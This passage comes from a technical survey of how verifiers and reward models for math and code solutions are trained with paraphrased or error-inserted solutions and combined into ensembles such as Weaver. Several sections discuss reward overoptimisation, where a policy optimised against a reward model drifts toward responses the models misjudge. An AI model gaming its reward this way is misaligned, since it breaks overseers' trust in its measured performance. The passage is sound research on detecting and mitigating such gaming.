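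When a generator is usually right, inserting errors into copies of its correct solutions can also balance the training set without discarding any labels. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) had the opposite imbalance. Its experts were sent the riskiest proofs to label, so the roughly 2,000 labels were skewed towards wrong proofs, and a verifier trained on them would reject too many proofs. The paper added about 1,200 correct examples by repairing wrong proofs.

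### One solution, altered both ways

The correct solution to the problem about Tim's streaming services has three lines: 20 × 0.8 = 16, 16 + 10 = 26, and 60 − 26 = 34. A paraphrase might be "The bundle costs $16, so with Netflix Tim pays $26 and saves $34." A new layout might put everything on one line, 60 − (0.8 × 20 + 10) = 34. Both are label-preserving perturbations because the solution remains correct. For a program, the equivalent would be renaming variables or removing extra whitespace.

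A label-flipping perturbation might change the first line to 20 × 0.8 = 18. If the editor changes nothing else, the solution still ends in the right answer, but its second line uses 16, which no earlier line produced. A verifier can spot that mismatch without checking the multiplication. If the editor carries the error through, the later lines become 18 + 10 = 28 and 60 − 28 = 32, and the verifier has to check the multiplication. This error is still easier to find than the natural mistake of taking $10 as the combined price of two services, which a verifier can find only by comparing the solution with the wording of the problem.

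Verifiers need training on both paraphrased solutions and solutions with inserted errors. A verifier trained only to treat paraphrases alike could succeed by giving every solution the same score. If it is trained only on inserted errors, it could learn to recognise the editor's writing, particularly if a language model edited all the wrong solutions and none of the correct ones. Having the same model paraphrase the correct solutions removes most of that cue.

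### The consistency loss

The simplest way to use a paraphrase is to add it to the training set with the original's label. A consistency loss goes further and penalises the verifier for scoring the two versions differently:

loss = classification loss + λ × (score of the solution − score of its paraphrase)²

Suppose the verifier gives Tim's correct solution 0.9 and the paraphrase 0.5. The classification loss on the original is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, and the squared difference between the scores is 0.16. Multiplying the squared difference by λ and adding the classification loss gives a total of 0.27 when λ = 1 and 1.71 when λ = 10. A verifier that gives both versions 0.5 has a classification loss of 0.69 and no penalty, so its total is higher than the first verifier's when λ = 1 but lower when λ = 10. A large λ can therefore make a verifier more consistent by moving its scores toward 0.5.

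The second term doesn't use the label, so a developer could also apply it to unlabeled solutions. For the same reason, it can't correct a verifier that is consistently wrong. If the verifier gives both a flawed solution and its paraphrase 0.999, the penalty is zero.

### What paraphrase training recovers

The main test of this loss used reward models for general assistants. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) took pairs of better and worse responses from the RewardBench benchmark and altered them in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged. Some alterations follow fixed templates, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases by Llama-3-70B, and five rounds of translation into Spanish and back. A third group is specific to a subject, such as renaming a program's variables.

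All ten of the leading reward models that Wu and colleagues tested lost accuracy. The result closest to verification involves a flaw in RewardBench's mathematics problems, where every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%, which shows that it had relied heavily on formatting.

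They then trained a reward model with the consistency loss, using a weight of 10 and a squared-error loss in place of classification. The training data were open-ended conversations, and Llama-3-70B generated the paraphrases. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly before and after the alterations.

| RewardBench subset | Standard training, original | Standard training, altered | Consistency loss, original | Consistency loss, altered |
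|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

Training with the consistency loss reduces the accuracy drop on altered Chat Hard pairs from 16.6 points to 8.7. But more than half of that reduction comes from lower accuracy on the original pairs, as one would expect from a heavy consistency penalty. On Safety, the model trained with this loss is less accurate both before and after the alterations.

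On Reasoning, accuracy rises by 3.2 points on altered pairs and falls by 1.7 on the originals. Chance-corrected retention across the alterations rises from 43% to 55%. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary labelled examples raises accuracy on the altered pairs by only 1.1 points, so most of the benefit comes from the consistency term rather than the extra data.

Wu and colleagues emphasise that training on paraphrases also helped with other alterations. In the Reasoning results, the average drop from the other alterations fell from 21.9 points to 16.6, even though the drop from paraphrasing itself rose from 4.9 to 5.5. The training conversations contained no explicit mathematics or code, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of training on paraphrased mathematical solutions. Some of the alterations are deliberately adversarial, so the average drop is probably larger than ordinary differences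 in style would cause.

The main results do not separate seen generators from held-out ones, and the same model wrote the training and test paraphrases. Consistency training can also fail in simpler settings. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that a classifier of user requests reached 90.9% accuracy with consistency training and 91.6% without it.

### Separating content from style

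Paraphrasing requires a model that can change a solution's style without changing its content. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, avoided rewriting by pairing existing responses with different prompts. They distinguish how well a response answers its prompt from "artifacts", features such as length or bold type that are the same whatever the prompt. Ordinary preference data can't separate the two if, say, the better response is nearly always longer.

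Their method takes two responses written for other prompts and labels them as tied, since neither answers the current prompt. If the reward model scores one higher, the difference must come from artifacts. They also pair a response to the current prompt with a response to a different one, and label the relevant response as better. This gives 14 new examples for each original. They kept only the new examples that an ordinary reward model got substantially wrong, which brought the dataset from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

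Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, but accuracy on Reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that such artifacts matter less in mathematics and code. Another possible cause of the drop is the rule that the relevant response always wins. This rule suits an assistant, because a mediocre answer to the right question is better than a good answer to another one. But a verifier should judge correctness, and training it to prefer a wrong solution over an irrelevant one rewards relevance instead. The ties don't have this problem, so they seem the better part of the method to borrow.

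In a more direct test, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred responses in the training data. They then added it at random to new samples and used each reward model to choose among them. The model trained on the swapped responses chose samples with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. This shows that swapping can reduce a model's reliance on a cue that nobody specified in advance, as long as the cue appears in the training data.

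Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combined this approach with label-flipping changes in a method called Crome. A language model first lists the features that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites answers to make one feature better or worse while changing as little else as possible, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. To teach indifference to style, Crome presents pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as tied. The loss for a tied pair is

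tie loss = −½ × [ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)],

where d is the difference between the two scores and σ turns it into a probability. The loss is smallest when d is 0, at 0.69, and rises to 1.13 when d is 2. It does much the same job as the squared difference in the consistency loss.

With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8%, and on Reasoning from 85.9% to 94.4%. In Srivastava and colleagues' reproduction of *reWordBench*, Crome beat the swapping method on 21 of 23 alterations. However, Crome's accuracy was 19.8% lower there than on RewardBench, compared with 21.5% lower for the swapping method, so much of Crome's lead on altered inputs comes from its higher accuracy on the original ones.

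Their ablations support using both kinds of alteration. Every version with tied pairs outperformed one trained only on better and worse rewrites. On each benchmark, another source of ties outperformed plain paraphrases. The unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On *reWordBench*, rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its own style worked best.

Both teams also used their reward models to choose among samples from Gemma-2-9B-IT, a model newer than most or all of their preference data, so it was probably a held-out generator. Crome picked better solutions to GSM8K problems than either an ordinary reward model or the swapping method, across different numbers of samples. This is encouraging for transfer, but neither team ran the same comparison on a generator that had supplied training data, so it is unclear whether the generator gap shrank or the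 reward model improved across all generators.

### Inserted errors and natural ones

Inserted errors are useful only if a verifier that learns to catch them also catches the errors that generators make. The best-known critic trained on inserted errors is CriticGPT, which OpenAI built to write comments pointing out bugs in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid experienced programmers to insert subtle bugs into code by ChatGPT and describe each one as if they had found it in review. The programmers also checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code, and the small ones struggled, so the edits left no obvious trace.

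*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* tests CriticGPT on both inserted bugs and natural ones from ChatGPT's answers. The inserted bugs were harder for people to find and more severe on average, contrary to the usual worry that artificial errors are too easy. The programmers who inserted them had made them hard to find on purpose, and the natural bugs were all ones that someone had already caught.

The training transferred to natural bugs, where human raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 63% of the time. In automatic evaluations, a version trained only on critiques of unaltered code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because raters agree less about which critique is better when nobody has told them where the bug is. If so, inserted bugs helped mainly by making the labels more reliable, and the variety of errors mattered less.

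CriticGPT's training on inserted bugs transferred only partly to natural ones. Without its search procedure, its advantage over ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and it learned not to report kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. In another experiment, on hard competition problems, an early critic did not significantly help people tell a passing solution from a failing one. The researchers had sampled many solutions to get each pair, and the critics could not spot the bugs in the failing ones. A best-of-N verifier faces this sort of error because it chooses from many attempts at hard problems. The main tests used only answers from ChatGPT, so they included no held-out generator.

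*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), the best-known collection of inserted errors in mathematics, is a test set. It contains 6,216 cases, made by having GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions from PRM800K. The cases are sorted into nine categories, which show what kinds of errors a PRM misses. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 78.5 on false statements made with great confidence, 57.6 on missing conditions and 49.0 on redundant steps. Human annotators scored 81.6 on missing conditions and 80.2 on redundancy.

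Researchers also disagree about whether a redundant step should count as an error. Song and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't make a solution incorrect, but they penalise a PRM for accepting one. *EST-PRM* (2026) treats added steps as a label-preserving change and faults PRMs whose scores rise when a solution gets longer. It reports a score inflation rate of 47.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM with this change. A PRM that learned to ignore harmless padding would do better on the *EST-PRM* test and worse on Song and colleagues' test, so developers have to decide which behaviour they want before altering solutions.

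*PRMBench* gives little evidence of how well verifiers handle solutions from unfamiliar generators. GPT-4o made all of its flawed solutions by altering correct ones from PRM800K. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves out PRMs trained on PRM800K when it reports *PRMBench* scores, because their training data may include the original solutions. The only *PRMBench* solutions from another generator are 165 correct ones from QwQ, and a verifier can do well on these by accepting everything. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a general model that Song and colleagues prompted to act as a critic, scored 100 on them and 52.6 overall.

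*CriticLean* (2025) mixes natural and inserted errors to train a critic of mathematical statements translated into Lean. The natural errors are 2,000 translations that failed to compile. Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted subtler errors into correct translations, using a checklist of error types. Adding these is sensible, since failed translations are easy to collect but the compiler already catches them. However, a checklist can only supply errors that someone has thought of.

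Two studies of models checking their own reasoning suggest that training on natural errors may transfer better than training on inserted ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that training small models to correct inserted errors in multiplication and sudoku did not elicit self-correction. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained a model to verify its own solutions, then had it continue from partial reasoning that contained mistakes inserted by GPT-4.1. It recovered more often than the base model or one trained only to solve problems. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, and neither study trained a separate verifier.

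### When a paraphrase changes the label

A model that paraphrases Tim's solution might write that the bundle takes 20% off "the $10 price of Hulu and Disney Plus". That reads naturally but repeats the mistake in the flawed solution. The paraphrase would still be labeled correct in the training set, and the consistency loss would push the verifier to score it like the original. The verifier would then learn to ignore the small differences it needs to detect. A capable model can also do the reverse and silently correct the mistake in a wrong solution while paraphrasing it.

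Srivastava and colleagues object to paraphrases mainly because a rewrite can change the content of an answer by accident. Wu and colleagues could not strictly guarantee that their paraphrases kept the meaning, and relied on small manual checks. For some other alterations, they required the new text to score as similar to the old on a general-purpose measure of meaning. That is a weak safeguard for mathematics, where replacing one digit can make a solution wrong while leaving the text almost identical. Inserting errors can also go wrong. People who checked a tenth of *PRMBench* judged just over 92% of the changes to be correct and reasonable. If the rest of the set is similar, up to 8% of its cases, or about 500, have a faulty change.

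Developers can check each rewrite. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) does this for generator fine-tuning data. A simple rule first compares the final answer with the reference, and DeepSeek-V3.2 then judges the reasoning of the rewrites that pass. This works for correct solutions, but for wrong ones the developer has to confirm that the original error is still there. Comparing final answers can't confirm this when the original reached the right number by bad reasoning. The reasoning check also needs a model that can already judge solutions, so the labels on hard problems are only as reliable as that model's judgments.

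Another approach is to rewrite examples using rules that cannot change the label. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026) generates its rewrites with a program that converts units, so a claim in kilometres becomes the same claim in metres. Using a tool to rename a program's variables is similarly safe. But fixed rules produce less variety, because they can't turn an equation into a worked argument or choose another method.

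Whether a change preserves the label also depends on what the verifier judges. *CompassVerifier* (2025) trains a verifier of final answers on responses from reasoning models, and removes up to the first 60% of their thinking. This doesn't affect whether the final answer is correct, so the label still holds. For a PRM, which judges each step, the same cut could invalidate the labels by removing the justification for every remaining step.

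### From altered solutions to new generators

A paraphrase changes how a solution reads but usually keeps its method, the order of its ideas and any mistakes. Solutions from a new generator may differ in all of these. Paraphrasing may also add less stylistic variety than it appears to, because a single model usually writes all the paraphrases. If Llama rewrites every solution, the verifier trains on the original generator's style and Llama's, and a third generator may resemble neither. Using several models to paraphrase would add more styles, but not new methods or mistakes.

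Testing this would require training one verifier on a generator's original solutions and another on the same solutions plus altered versions, then comparing both on seen and held-out generators. Mohsin and colleagues came close to this test with their coding verifier. Training it largely on mutated patches raised the share of wrong patches it rejected by 19 percentage points on familiar mutations and 23 on repairs by independent systems, although part of the gain could come from the verifier becoming stricter.

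The best evidence that gains from training on artificial errors can carry over to new generators comes from a verifier that judges each patch by running a test. A verifier that only reads a solution has more opportunity to learn signs of artificial editing, so its gains may not carry over as well.

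## Combining several verifiers

Training on mixed or altered solutions can make a single verifier harder to fool. A developer can also run several verifiers and combine their scores into one verdict, in the hope that a flaw that fools one member of this ensemble will not fool the rest. This would be most useful in best-of-N, where a single overrated solution can spoil the result.

Ensembles could help with unfamiliar generators if their members have learned different shortcuts. Suppose one verifier adds 0.2 to the score of short solutions, because generator A's short solutions tend to be correct, and another adds 0.2 to long ones because of generator B. Every solution by a new generator gets one of these bonuses, so averaging the two scores adds 0.1 whatever the length, and the ranking depends on what else the verifiers have learned. Training one verifier on the pooled solutions of A and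 B is meant to produce the same cancellation, but an ensemble can use verifiers that already exist. If both verifiers learned from A, however, averaging their scores keeps the whole bonus for short solutions.

### Mean, minimum and penalised mean

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores s₁, …, s_k that k models give to one solution:

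mean = (s₁ + … + s_k) / k

minimum = the lowest of the k scores

penalised mean = mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement. In the example below, three verifiers score two candidate solutions, and λ is 1.

| Candidate | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
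| A | 0.90, 0.90, 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.080 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.68, 0.70, 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.0003 | 0.68 |

The mean picks A, while the minimum and the penalised mean pick B. B is the better choice if the third verifier gave A a low score because it alone detected an error, but A is better if the score was low only because of A's layout.

The penalised mean switches from A to B once λ exceeds about 0.25. A suitable λ depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the difference between two means but quadruples the variances. The minimum has no λ to tune, but it requires all the verifiers to use the same scale. If one verifier never scores above 0.5, its score will usually be the minimum.

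Taking the minimum score also rejects many correct solutions. Suppose five verifiers err independently, each rejecting 10% of correct solutions and accepting 25% of wrong ones. Requiring all five to accept a solution lets through only 0.1% of the wrong solutions but rejects 41% of the correct ones. This works well in best-of-N when many of the candidates are correct, since the developer needs only one of them, but poorly when the developer needs a verdict on every solution.

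### What voting can gain

When verifiers give yes-or-no verdicts, the simplest rule is a majority vote. Three verifiers that are each right 75% of the time, and make their mistakes independently, reach the right verdict with probability

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 84.4%.

If five verifiers are each correct 75% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is correct 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, accuracy stays at 75% no matter how many verifiers vote. Real verifiers fall somewhere between these two cases.

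Giving verifiers equal votes also works badly when they differ in quality. If three independent verifiers are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 87.6% of the time, less often than the best one alone. A developer therefore needs some idea of which verifiers are more accurate.

### Building the members

The easiest way to make an ensemble is to train the same model several times with different random seeds. The seed changes the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new parameters. Combining the trained models averages out some of the randomness of training, but they all learn from the same solutions, so they can pick up the same shortcuts.

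Running five full-sized verifiers takes about five times the computation of running one. Training several small scoring heads on a shared model avoids most of the extra computation, because the model processes each solution only once. However, the heads all depend on the same internal representations, so they tend to miss the same errors. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are a compromise in which each ensemble member adds a small set of trained parameters to a common base model. They save memory, but the developer still has to run the model once per adapter.

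Ensemble members can differ more if they start from different base models or train on solutions from different generators. Different training data seems the most promising way to address the generator gap, since it can give the members opposing shortcuts, like the length shortcuts described above. When the verifiers are general-purpose models, using different prompts is an easier alternative, as in AURORA's labelling.

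In weight averaging, the developer fine-tunes several copies of a verifier and merges them into one model by averaging each parameter across the copies. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single member. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) argued for doing this with reward models in *WARM*. The copies need the same architecture, so a developer can't merge a Llama verifier with a Qwen one. The merged model also gives only one score per solution, so the developer can't take the minimum of the members' scores or penalise their variance.

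If the main purpose of the ensemble is to measure uncertainty, one model may be enough. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use a reward model's embedding of each response, which is the list of numbers in its last layer just before it computes the score. Their measure is

uncertainty = b × √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

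where e is the embedding of the new response, M summarises the embeddings of the training responses, and b is a constant. M is the sum of eeᵀ over the training responses, plus a constant multiple of the identity matrix. Suppose embeddings have just two numbers, all 99 training responses have the embedding (1, 0), and the constant is 1. M then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A new response at (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1b, while one at (0, 1), a direction absent from training, has an uncertainty of b.

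The formula takes little compute because the developer can calculate M⁻¹ once, before using the reward model. Its derivation assumes an infinitely wide network, but the measure tracked the reward model's actual error in tests with a known true reward. The paper then trains the generator against the worst final layer within the uncertainty range, and proves that this is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately.

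Applied to verifiers, this measure should flag solutions from a new generator that look unlike the training solutions. It would miss a wrong solution whose embedding is similar to theirs, such as one with a subtle error in ordinary textbook prose. An ensemble with different base models has some chance of catching that error, because another model may represent the solution differently.

### Ensembles under heavy optimisation

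Coste and colleagues tested reward models for general instructions, so their experiment concerns human preferences, not correctness. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model wrote pairs of responses, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, used as a stand-in for the true preferences, labelled the better response in each pair. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They then trained five small reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed. Most results use reward models with 44 million parameters.

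In best-of-N, Coste and colleagues let the small reward models choose among as many as 12,500 responses. With a single reward model, the true score of the chosen response tends to fall once N is large enough, as accuracy did for Cobbe and colleagues. The score did not fall with the minimum or the penalised mean, but it still fell with the plain mean when the labels were noisy. The ensembles raised the final true score above the average for a single small reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

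In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced the decline in true score, but prevented it only when Coste and colleagues added a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered its final score considerably. With noisy labels, the variance among the five reward models grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on their mean, because training pushed it towards responses on which they disagreed. With the penalised mean, the variance grew only about 20%.

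Four members did nearly as well as five in most cases, and the gains persisted with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters. The size of the gains is somewhat surprising, since only the seed changed between members. One plausible reason is that each small model fits the wrong labels differently, which would also explain the larger gain with noisy labels. Changing the seed would help less with a shortcut present throughout the training data, since all five models could learn it.

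The best-of-N test provides little evidence about unfamiliar generators, because the same fine-tuned language model wrote the training responses and the candidates. Reinforcement learning is a closer test, because the generator changed while the reward models stayed fixed. In that test, the conservative rules were more robust than a single reward model. But the generator was still a modified version of the original, with much the same style and abilities, so the change was smaller than a switch to another model family.

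### How Weaver weights its verifiers

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents Weaver, a system that combines verifiers whose accuracy varies widely. It uses 33 existing verifiers, some reward models and others general-purpose models prompted to judge correctness. A developer usually lacks the labels to find out which verifiers are best on a new task.

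Weaver first rescales each verifier's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then converts them to yes-or-no votes, using a threshold set on a small labelled sample of about 1% of the questions, or 5 to 10 per benchmark. It also uses this sample to estimate how often the generator is right.

Weaver next drops verifiers that accept or reject almost every solution. If between 20% and 80% of the solutions are correct, it drops any verifier that accepts less than 20% or more than 80% of them. In an ablation, this raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%. Nearly all the gain came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where accuracy rose from 52.0% to 72.7%.

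Weaver then estimates each remaining verifier's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. A simplified case shows how this is possible without labels. Suppose each verifier is equally accurate on correct and wrong solutions, and the verifiers make their mistakes independently. Two verifiers with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

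For the three verifiers above, with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, the first and second agree on 74% of solutions, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. Only two sets of accuracies could produce these three agreement rates, either the true ones, or 10%, 20% and 40%. Assuming that most verifiers are better than chance rules out the second set. Weaver solves a more general version of this problem, with separate accuracies for correct and wrong solutions, by fitting all pairs of verifiers at once.

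The calculation gives badly wrong estimates if the verifiers make the same mistakes. Suppose two of the three were copies of a verifier that is right 60% of the time, and the third was right 90% of the time. Because the copies would always agree, their estimated accuracy would be 100%, and the better verifier's would be 58%.

The last step turns the estimated accuracies into weights. In the simplified case, a yes from the 90% verifier multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a no divides them by 9. The factors for the 80% and 60% verifiers are 4 and 1.5. If the odds start even, and the best verifier returns yes while the other two return no, the odds become 9/(4 × 1.5) = 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. A majority vote would reject the same solution. Weaver calculates this probability for every candidate and picks the candidate with the highest value.

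### What Weaver gains

In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 solutions to each question, and each method had to pick one. MMLU College and MMLU Pro are tests of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
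| Majority vote on final answers | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| Top reward model on RewardBench | 78.2 | 49.7 | 86.0 | 77.0 | 72.7 |
| Mean of the top 10 on RewardBench | 75.4 | 41.3 | 88.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 87.7 |
| Perfect verifier | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 91.9 |

Most of Weaver's 18.6-point lead over the unweighted ensemble seems to come from having suitable verifiers, and only a few points from how Weaver weights them. The unweighted ensemble consists of the ten reward models with the highest scores on RewardBench, which mostly tests general preferences. In a later comparison in the same paper, an unweighted ensemble averages 85.3% on these benchmarks, within three points of Weaver. It is unclear which verifiers the second ensemble contains, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues may have used labels to choose them.

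On MATH500, the most accurate single reward model reached 94.4%, slightly above Weaver, although a developer would need labels to identify that model. Combining different models did help on GPQA Diamond, the hardest benchmark. The best single reward model there reached only 58.4%, and averaging the five most accurate raised this to 64.1%. Running the best model five times with different prompts lowered its accuracy to 55.3%.

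Weaver's clearest advantage is that it needs few labels. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also learned the weights by logistic regression, which fits them directly to labelled solutions. With labels for 1% of the data, this reached 70.5% on MATH500 and 55.9% on GPQA Diamond, far below Weaver. (Two of the paper's ablations disagree about Weaver's own average with 1% of the labels, giving 84.5% and 87.5%.)

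The Weaver paper also reports results on solutions from a weaker generator, Llama 3.1 8B, with verifiers of at most 8 billion parameters. Weaver averaged 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for majority voting. For this experiment, Weaver used different verifiers and estimated its weights again from the new solutions, so this isn't a test on a held-out generator. It shows that the procedure works for a second generator, but not that weights from one generator suit another.

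The weights will probably need to change for a new generator. Zhou and colleagues found that a verifier's accuracy depends on which generator's errors it has to catch, and the share of correct solutions changes too. A developer can refit Weaver with unlabelled solutions from the new generator and the answers to a handful of questions. This makes Weaver a practical way to adapt, provided that some of the verifiers can still judge that generator's solutions.

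### Distilling the ensemble into one model

Running 33 verifiers on 100 solutions per question takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single model with about 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver. Given a question and a solution, it predicts the probability that Weaver assigned. It reached 71.8% on GPQA Diamond, while the full system reached 73.2% in the same comparison. The paper gives two figures for how much of Weaver's performance the smaller model keeps across tasks, 98.2% and 98.7%.

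The paper also claims a 99.97% reduction in computation. Its own figures, 35.35 exaFLOPs per question for the full ensemble and 1.01 for the small model, give a reduction of about 97%. This is still large, but it is about 35-fold rather than the claimed three orders of magnitude.

The small model needs a lot of training data from the task. These results come from training on 80% of the data and testing on the remaining 20%. With only 5% for training, accuracy on GPQA Diamond was 42.6%, no better than taking the generator's first solution. A model of this size is unlikely to have learned to check graduate-level science from a few hundred questions. The paper does not report whether all the solutions to a question were kept on the same side of the split. If they weren't, the small model could have learned the right answers to some test questions during training.

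Distillation may also bring back the problem that the ensemble was meant to solve. The ensemble's verifiers have many different training histories, but the small model learns only from solutions by Llama 3.3 70B. It can therefore learn patterns specific to that generator, just as a verifier trained on ordinary labels can. Distilling on solutions from several generators would be a natural remedy, and the ensemble could label them without human help.

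### One ensemble, eight generators

In *Multi-Agent Verification*, Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) tested the same ensemble on many generators without refitting any weights. They made 20 verifiers by prompting two inexpensive models, Gemini-1.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, to check different aspects of a solution in different ways. One verifier might go through the mathematics step by step, while another looks for mistakes in unit conversions. Each verifier votes yes or no on each solution, and the solution with the most yes votes is selected.

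Giving every verifier an equal vote is simple, but it can count votes from verifiers whose checks don't apply to the problem. In one example, the verifier that checks unit conversions approved a wrong solution because the problem had no units to convert. To reduce such cases, a subset of the 20 verifiers was chosen for each subject and used for all eight generators. The table shows the percentage of 300 competition mathematics problems solved when choosing among 16 solutions. The single reward model was the top open 8-billion-parameter model on RewardBench at the time.

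| Generator | Ensemble | Majority vote on final answers | Single reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 66.0 | 59.0 | 61.7 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 72.7 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.0 | 74.7 | 72.3 |
| GPT-4o | 76.3 | 77.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.0 | 22.0 | 21.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7 | 61.0 | 54.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.7 | 51.7 | 55.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 62.3 | 55.7 | 59.3 |

The ensemble beats majority voting for six of the eight generators, and its average gain over all eight is 3.1 points. It also beats the single reward model for every generator except GPT-4o. It is encouraging that the ensemble helped generators from five families. However, Lifshitz and colleagues chose the subset of verifiers with the best average performance on validation problems across these same eight generators, so no generator was held out from that choice.

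A version that uses all 20 verifiers avoids this problem because its members weren't selected for particular generators. Lifshitz and colleagues compare it with the chosen subsets for the four Gemini and GPT generators. On MMLU Pro it averages 69.2%, compared with 70.4% for the chosen subset and 68.8% for majority voting. On GPQA Diamond the figures are 48.5%, 50.0% and 48.0%. Its lead of about half a point over majority voting is too small to count as a gain on test sets of 300 and 100 questions. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues rebuilt the method with Llama 3.3 70B as the only judge, it also showed no gain over majority voting, averaging 71.6% against 72.2%.

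They also tested whether combining verdicts from different verifiers works better than combining repeated verdicts from the best one. With the same number of votes, the varied set did better for all four generators on MMLU Pro, by 1.2 points on average. On GPQA Diamond, it gained 8 points with GPT-4o-mini but lost 6 with Gemini-1.5-Pro. The benefit of variety may be small here because all 20 verifiers rely on the same two models.

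An ensemble that works for most generators can still fail on one. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the chosen ensemble reached between 59% and 92% for seven of the generators. For Gemma-2-9B it reached only 32%, while the single reward model reached 51% choosing among solutions by the same generator. The ensemble evidently often chose incorrect programs from Gemma-2-9B when correct ones were available.

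## Using disagreement to withhold verdicts and choose labels

When the verifiers in an ensemble give the same solution very different scores, some of those scores must be far off. A developer can withhold the verdict on such a solution and send it to a more expensive judge, such as a human expert or a larger model. The developer can also use disagreement to choose training data, by paying for labels only on solutions where the verifiers disagree.

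Withholding verdicts and choosing labels both depend on verifiers disagreeing more about the solutions they are likely to misjudge. To help with unfamiliar generators, disagreement also has to rise when verifiers become less accurate.

### Missing data and ambiguous cases

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more training data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the labels. If a problem is worded so loosely that experts disagree about whether a solution answers it, more training data won't remove the uncertainty.

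Suppose three verifiers give one solution scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and all give another 0.5. Both means are 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.33 for the first solution and zero for the second. The wide spread suggests that the training data fit several rules and each verifier learned a different one. Three scores of 0.5 suggest an ambiguous case, if the verifiers were trained on enough similar ones. A mean near 0.5 therefore can't distinguish missing data from ambiguity, while the spread mostly reflects missing data.

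### Sending doubtful solutions to a better judge

In a hypothetical example, three verifiers judge 1,000 solutions from a familiar generator. They agree on 700, and 665 of those shared verdicts (95%) are correct. An expert who never errs judges the other 300, so total accuracy is 96.5%.

The developer then switches to a new generator. The verifiers still agree on 700 solutions but are right on only 85% of them, or 595. Total accuracy falls to 89.5%. The number of wrong verdicts triples from 35 to 105, but the expert still receives 300 cases, so the developer can't detect the change from the amount of disagreement.

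If disagreement had risen instead, the system would have remained accurate. Suppose the verifiers agreed on only 500 of the new solutions and were still right on 95% of those. Total accuracy would be 97.5%, and the developer would see from the 200 extra cases sent to the expert that something had changed.

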